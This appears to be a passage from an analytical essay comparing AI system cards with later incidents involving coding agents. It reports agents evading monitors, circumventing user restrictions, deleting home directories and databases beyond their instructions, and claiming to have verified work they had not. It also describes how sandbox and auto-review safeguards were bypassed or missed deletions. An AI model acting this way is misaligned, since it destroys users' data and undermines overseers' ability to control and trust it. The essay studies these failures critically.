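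| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.6% (487) | 11.5% (495) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% (166) | 6.0% (168) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.5% (3,741) | 16.0% (3,928) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.4% (46) | 12.5% (48) |

The best available test compares Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic had reported in its system card that Opus 4.6 used unapproved workarounds more often than earlier models in some tests. Monitor evasion was more common with Opus 4.6 (16.0%) than with Opus 4.5 (6.0%). This difference is in the direction Anthropic reported, and it is too large to be ordinary sampling error if the sessions are independent.

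However, they aren't independent, since many come from the same users. People also gave the two models different work. A few users with strict review rules who mostly ran Opus 4.6 could produce the same gap. Transluce warns that comparisons between models are unreliable for this reason. These figures also can't test the card's more reassuring finding, that Opus 4.6 was more careful than Opus 4.5 about wiping data.

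These measurements can't rank OpenAI's models against one another, because OverEager-Gen includes only GPT-5.3-Codex and Transluce's comparison includes no OpenAI models. OpenAI's test implied that GPT-5.3-Codex overwrote a user's changes in 12% of cases, and Qu and colleagues found a rate of 13.8%, but the tests measure such different things that the similarity is presumably a coincidence. Claims about which company's agents behave better are still mostly anecdotal. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the post that inspired Transluce's rubrics, Ryan Greenblatt relays reports that overselling is less of a problem in Codex, but cautions that his own use of agents is not typical.

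I think the overlap is too small to say whether the cards rank models correctly. A study would need about 2,400 independent sessions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that one model's severe evasion rate was half of another's 1.9%. Transluce has that many only for Opus 4.6. Replaying the same tasks with each model, which Transluce also recommends, would take fewer resources.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI made the most direct comparison so far of a developer's predictions with later use, but it covers only chat.

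### Why incident databases can't settle the question

Incident databases collect reports of harm, so they can show that a failure is possible and sometimes how it happened. They don't record how many sessions ended without harm. For two models, A and B, the ratio of reported incidents is

$$\frac{R_A}{R_B} = \frac{r_A}{r_B} \times \frac{N_A}{N_B} \times \frac{q_A}{q_B}$$

Here *r* is the true rate of incidents per session, *N* is the number of sessions, and *q* is the share of incidents that reach the database. Suppose model A has six reports and model B has one. If A also has three times as many sessions, and its users are twice as likely to publicize a loss, the two models have the same incident rate. A database contains only the reports on the left of the equation, but comparing the models' safety requires the first ratio on the right.

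Claims about settings have the same problem. OpenAI found that the July deletions most commonly occurred in full-access mode, but that alone doesn't show the mode contributed to them. If most sessions ran in that mode, most deletions would occur there even if the mode made no difference. The way the `$HOME` error works is better evidence that the mode contributed.

Benchmarks can have the same bias. Qu and colleagues based some of their categories on publicized incidents, including the Replit deletion, so their scenarios partly reflect which failures attracted attention. Like OpenAI's overwrite scores, their rates don't measure how often users run into such situations.

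Recorded sessions include harmless ones, but they can miss the most serious losses. One of the tools whose sessions Tang and colleagues studied saves its logs inside the project folder, and the researchers could collect only logs that developers had later uploaded to GitHub. If an agent wipes the folder before the upload, it deletes the log too. Such a loss would be more likely to appear in an incident database.

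## Whether users and companies could act on the warnings

Outside measurements can test whether a card describes a model correctly. But a reader who knows that an agent sometimes deletes things still has to work out how to prevent the deletions, and OpenAI's cards include little guidance on that.

### The advice in the cards

The protection that would have mattered most in July was Codex's sandbox, which OpenAI described in its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. The sandbox is on by default on Mac, Linux and Windows, and it blocks network access and edits outside the current project.

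The network block probably matters more than it seems, because tests can't empty a production database on another server if they can't connect to it. If Bruno Lemos's database was on a remote server, the default settings, which also protect home directories, would probably have saved it.

The February card also mentions a cloud version, in which the agent works in an isolated container on OpenAI's servers and can't access the user's computer. Someone worried about personal files could have used that version.

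However, OpenAI put this information in a chapter on the product and the warning about destructive actions in a separate chapter on the model. The warning did not include advice to keep the sandbox on. OpenAI also explained that if a command fails inside the sandbox, the user can approve running it outside with full access.

The July card for GPT-5.6 has no section on the sandbox. OpenAI advised only that the agent be supervised during long tasks, then immediately described how much the model had sped up its own development. The advice is in the alignment chapter, not among the six points in the introduction that OpenAI called most important.

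OpenAI did not explain what supervision involves. Supervision could mean reading each command before it runs, watching the agent work or checking the files afterwards, and only the first reliably prevents a deletion. Thezvi, who reviewed the preview card before the general release, objected that "users are increasingly not supervising the work. That's the whole idea." GPT-5.6 came with a setting called Ultra that supports his point. It lets the model start sub-agents, and a user can't easily follow several at once.

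### Supervision in practice

In Codex, users supervise the agent mostly through approval prompts. In an illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, based on OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user for approval. If a person took ten seconds to read each one (an invented figure), the 720 requests would take two hours and all 10,000 actions would take about 28. Longer tasks give users more to review, which makes the advice to supervise them harder to follow.

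Some users get around the prompts. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI, the company that wrote the advice, had allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox. This exception is almost as broad as full access, because a Python script can delete anything its user can delete.

Customers had similar reasons. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, the user who lost about 240 GB in March explained that he had turned on full access because the sandboxed agent couldn't create files without running Python scripts.

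It would help to know how many customers run agents without a sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues name the switch to full access as a risk but don't report what share of customers or employees make it. Their nearest figure is for OpenAI's staff, whose sessions with Auto-review made up most of their token use in the Codex desktop app by the end of April. A few heavy users could account for much of that, and customers may behave differently.

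OpenAI introduced Auto-review to reduce the burden of approval prompts on users. In the snapshot, it approved 713 of the 720 requests and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, few enough for a person to realistically give each one proper attention.

Auto-review is good at stopping overeager actions, but it doesn't catch them all. It denied 90.3% of the synthetic cases that OpenAI wrote to test this. Vaughan reports that it catches 96.1% of malicious behavior, but that figure comes from a different test, which checks whether the reviewer would reject at least one action in a whole run. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. It also reviews only requests to leave the sandbox, so it does not review an agent's overwriting of files inside the project.

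Vaughan describes two failures of Auto-review. In the first, a change altered the reviewer's policy and behavior, and OpenAI released a Codex update on 13 July to undo it. A user who had followed the best available advice could therefore have had a weaker reviewer than expected for a time. The second failure comes from a GitHub report in April. An agent converting a project from Python to Go decided that the new version was complete enough and deleted the project, and Auto-review approved the command. Vaughan's details need some caution because he names the agent as Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released in April. But the report still illustrates a real difficulty, because the reviewer would have had to know whether the conversion was finished, which is much harder than recognizing a dangerous command.

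Even the default settings may not prevent data loss. A later post in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* describes a Mac whose Documents folder lost its contents on 22 September 2026, the day its owner first used the Codex app. The session log showed a sandbox limited to a Codex subfolder and contained no command to delete or move the missing files. The cause is unconfirmed and may have had nothing to do with the agent. Either way, choosing the right mode doesn't rule out such losses, so backups are still worth having.

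Better tools could reduce the conflict between safety and convenience. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents YoloFS, a file system for coding agents. On 112 routine tasks, it required fewer user interactions than the baseline, with the same success rate. This suggests that a tool can protect files without prompting users more often, although routine tasks are the easier cases.

### What changed in Codex after July

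OpenAI responded to the July deletions mainly by changing Codex. According to Vaughan, an update on 16 July made Codex detect more forms of forced deletion and give clearer reasons when it rejected a command. Clear reasons are useful because users see them when the danger arises, without having to read a card.

Vaughan also claims that Codex blocks commands such as `rm -rf $HOME` whatever the approval setting, and that the detector already covered `rm -rf` before the update. This is hard to reconcile with Matt Shumer's loss on 10 July, when a sub-agent ran `rm -rf` on the full path of his home directory. Perhaps the detector didn't apply in full-access mode, or it missed the command because the path was written out instead of given as `$HOME`. Vaughan warns that a list of known patterns can't cover every way of writing a destructive command.

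In a statement quoted by Slashdot, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux promised to update the developer message, which is an instruction to the model. The Decoder instead reported that OpenAI was updating its developer docs, which sounds like new guidance for customers. Of the measures Sottiaux listed, only the plan to guide people towards safer permission modes was advice to users.

Renascence reports that OpenAI later made Codex check the target of every deletion command and removed a way to enter full-access mode by accident. Both changes work even if the user doesn't know about the danger, so they are more dependable than a warning. They don't help people who run the same model in another company's harness.

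According to OpenAI's July card, companies that run the model in their own harness through the API can also write a policy for when the model must ask for confirmation while operating a computer. Sol doesn't always follow such policies, and thezvi remarked that an employee who checked before risky actions 93% of the time would not inspire confidence.

OpenAI also has a reason not to make the model ask about everything. One test in the July card counts unnecessary requests for confirmation as avoiding work. Users would soon turn off an agent that asked before every step, or approve its requests without reading them.

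### How low a low rate is

OpenAI wrote in the July card that "absolute rates remain low", but gave no number in the text. A reader can't do much with that, because a low rate can still mean severe actions every day. For example, at a hypothetical rate of one severe action per 100,000 sessions, a million sessions a day would produce ten.

The same rate looks very different to different customers:

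| Who | Sessions a year | Expected severe actions a year |
|---|---|---|
| One developer, five sessions per working day | 1,250 | 0.0125, or about one in 80 years |
| A company with 2,000 such developers | 2.5 million | 25 |
| All users | 365 million | 3,650 |

The developer could reasonably call this rate low. The company's head of security could not.

The number also determines which precautions are worth the trouble. A precaution pays for itself if

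$$p \times L > c$$

where *p* is the chance of a severe action per session, *L* is the cost of the loss and *c* is the cost of the precaution per session, assuming the precaution always works. Suppose a loss would cost $10,000 and the developer's time is worth $60 an hour. At one severe action per 100,000 sessions, the expected loss is ten cents a session, which pays for six seconds of extra care. At one per 1,000, it is $10, which pays for ten minutes. Someone might describe either rate as low, but the first would justify a glance at the screen and the second a careful review of every session.

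Outsiders gave very different rates of misbehavior. Thezvi put level 3 circumvention of restrictions at 0.25% of tasks, or one in 400, and argued that this was not that low. Vaughan put destructive behavior at 0.019%, compared with 0.003% for GPT-5.5. Thezvi's rate is about 13 times Vaughan's, but both could be right because they describe different kinds of misbehavior. OpenAI's written summary includes neither figure, and Vaughan's is unconfirmed.

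For someone who gives an agent ten tasks every working day, a rate of 0.25% would mean about six circumventions a year, and a rate of 0.019% would mean about one destructive action every two years. The word "low" covers both rates, but a person worried about security controls would need the first number and a person worried about data loss would need the second.

Vaughan treats his 0.019% as a rate per action and concludes that a heavy user, with thousands of actions a day, would almost inevitably see a destructive event within a working week. But OpenAI's simulation grades a whole turn, which can include many commands. If the figure is a rate per turn, he has greatly overstated the danger.

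Vaughan also describes the difference between the two models as a 6.3-fold increase, which by his figures amounts to one extra destructive action in about 6,250 tasks. Readers need the two rates themselves, because the same result could be described alarmingly as "sixfold" or reassuringly as "low". OpenAI can evidently publish such figures, since in September it printed the counts for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

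### Whether a long card matches everything

A skeptic could say that these warnings matched the incidents only because the cards list so many faults. Suppose a card describes 20 faults, and each has a 10% chance of fitting any given incident. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one fits is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

A user who reads a system card with 20 warnings has no way to tell which one will matter, even though a journalist who searches the card after an incident will probably find a sentence that reads like a prediction of it.

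The July card is open to this criticism. OpenAI forecast that, in ChatGPT, Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. In the card's section on coding, OpenAI gave an example of Sol claiming to have verified an equation when it had not. The two passages concern different products and don't contradict each other. But the example would have looked like a warning if users had complained about false reports of finished work, and the forecast would have looked correct if they had not.

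OpenAI's comparison of Sol with its previous model, GPT-5.5, answers part of the objection. Nearly every coding agent sometimes exceeds its instructions, so a developer could say this about almost any model and be right. OpenAI said more specifically that Sol did it more often than GPT-5.5. It found that only some faults had become worse, so an incident is less likely to match one of those by chance. Given the comparison, a company could also have kept GPT-5.5 for unattended work until it knew more about Sol, though OpenAI didn't suggest this.

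The concrete examples help less, although a story about three wrongly chosen virtual machines is much more specific than a remark about carelessness. OpenAI gave three examples, about deletion, a false claim and misused credentials, and an incident resembling any of them would have looked like a correct prediction.

Thezvi's comments on the card are better evidence against the objection, because he wrote them before the general release, without knowing what would happen. He found two problems worrying for practical purposes, Sol's willingness to "blow past user restrictions" and its lying, and he called the fall in the overwrite score scary. A careful reader could therefore find the warning without hindsight. However, his comments on those sections don't mention home directories or the sandbox, so even he learned that there was reason to worry but not what precaution to take.

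### Who is responsible when the sandbox is off

Vaughan argues that the July deletions were not a model bug. In his view, users can't rely on any model to limit itself, so they should grant only access whose misuse they could tolerate, and allow full access only on a disposable machine.

There are good reasons to expect users and companies to act on the warnings. The sandbox was on by default, and the alternative is named `danger-full-access` in Codex's configuration file. Only the user knows whether a folder holds temporary files or the only copy of a year's work. Companies have even less excuse because, according to Vaughan, administrators can enforce a minimum level of protection on every developer's machine. That takes the decision away from an employee impatient to finish a task.

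According to Mediafax, Lemos held much the same view until he lost his own database. His case shows that someone can understand the risk and still accept it, though his change of mind doesn't prove either view.

But giving an agent access to a file is different from asking it to delete that file. People turn on full access so that the agent can install software or work across several folders without stopping. Anyone who says users consented to the deletions by granting access is assuming that whatever isn't prohibited is allowed. OpenAI itself named that assumption as a cause of Sol's misbehavior.

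It is also unclear how freely users chose full-access mode. Some may have entered it by accident, and at least one turned it on because the sandbox interfered with ordinary work, a risk that Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge. A company has some responsibility for the result if it knows that its safe setting leads people to switch to an unsafe one.

Sottiaux did not blame the users. He said the deletions were unwanted even in full-access mode, rejecting the idea that full access makes any deletion acceptable. His statement was about how the product should work and did not offer anyone compensation.

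A reasonable way to divide the responsibility is to assign each loss to whoever could have prevented it most easily. For the `$HOME` error, that was OpenAI, because one check on deletion targets protects every Codex user, including those who have turned the sandbox off. Without it, each user would have to discover the danger separately. For the loss of an only copy, it was the user, because a backup also protects against disk failure and theft. Lemos bears more of the responsibility for his loss than Shumer does. If Lemos's tests could reach the production database, a new employee running them might have emptied it too.

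### Releases paused or withheld

A developer can also act on its own findings by holding a model back, which protects people who never read the card. OpenAI did not do this for Sol. It restricted the June preview, but thezvi reports that the White House had to approve who got access, so the restriction does not show that OpenAI was waiting to fix overeager behavior. Before release, OpenAI advised supervising Sol and called reducing the behavior a major focus of its research for future models.

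On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model built for long tasks. In September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

That fault is very close to the one OpenAI had described in Sol, yet OpenAI released Sol with a sentence of advice and did not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The newer model may have overstepped more often or more dangerously, or OpenAI may have become stricter after a summer of incidents. Comparable rates for the two models would help distinguish these explanations. Without them, customers can't tell how much unrequested action OpenAI now considers too much for a release.
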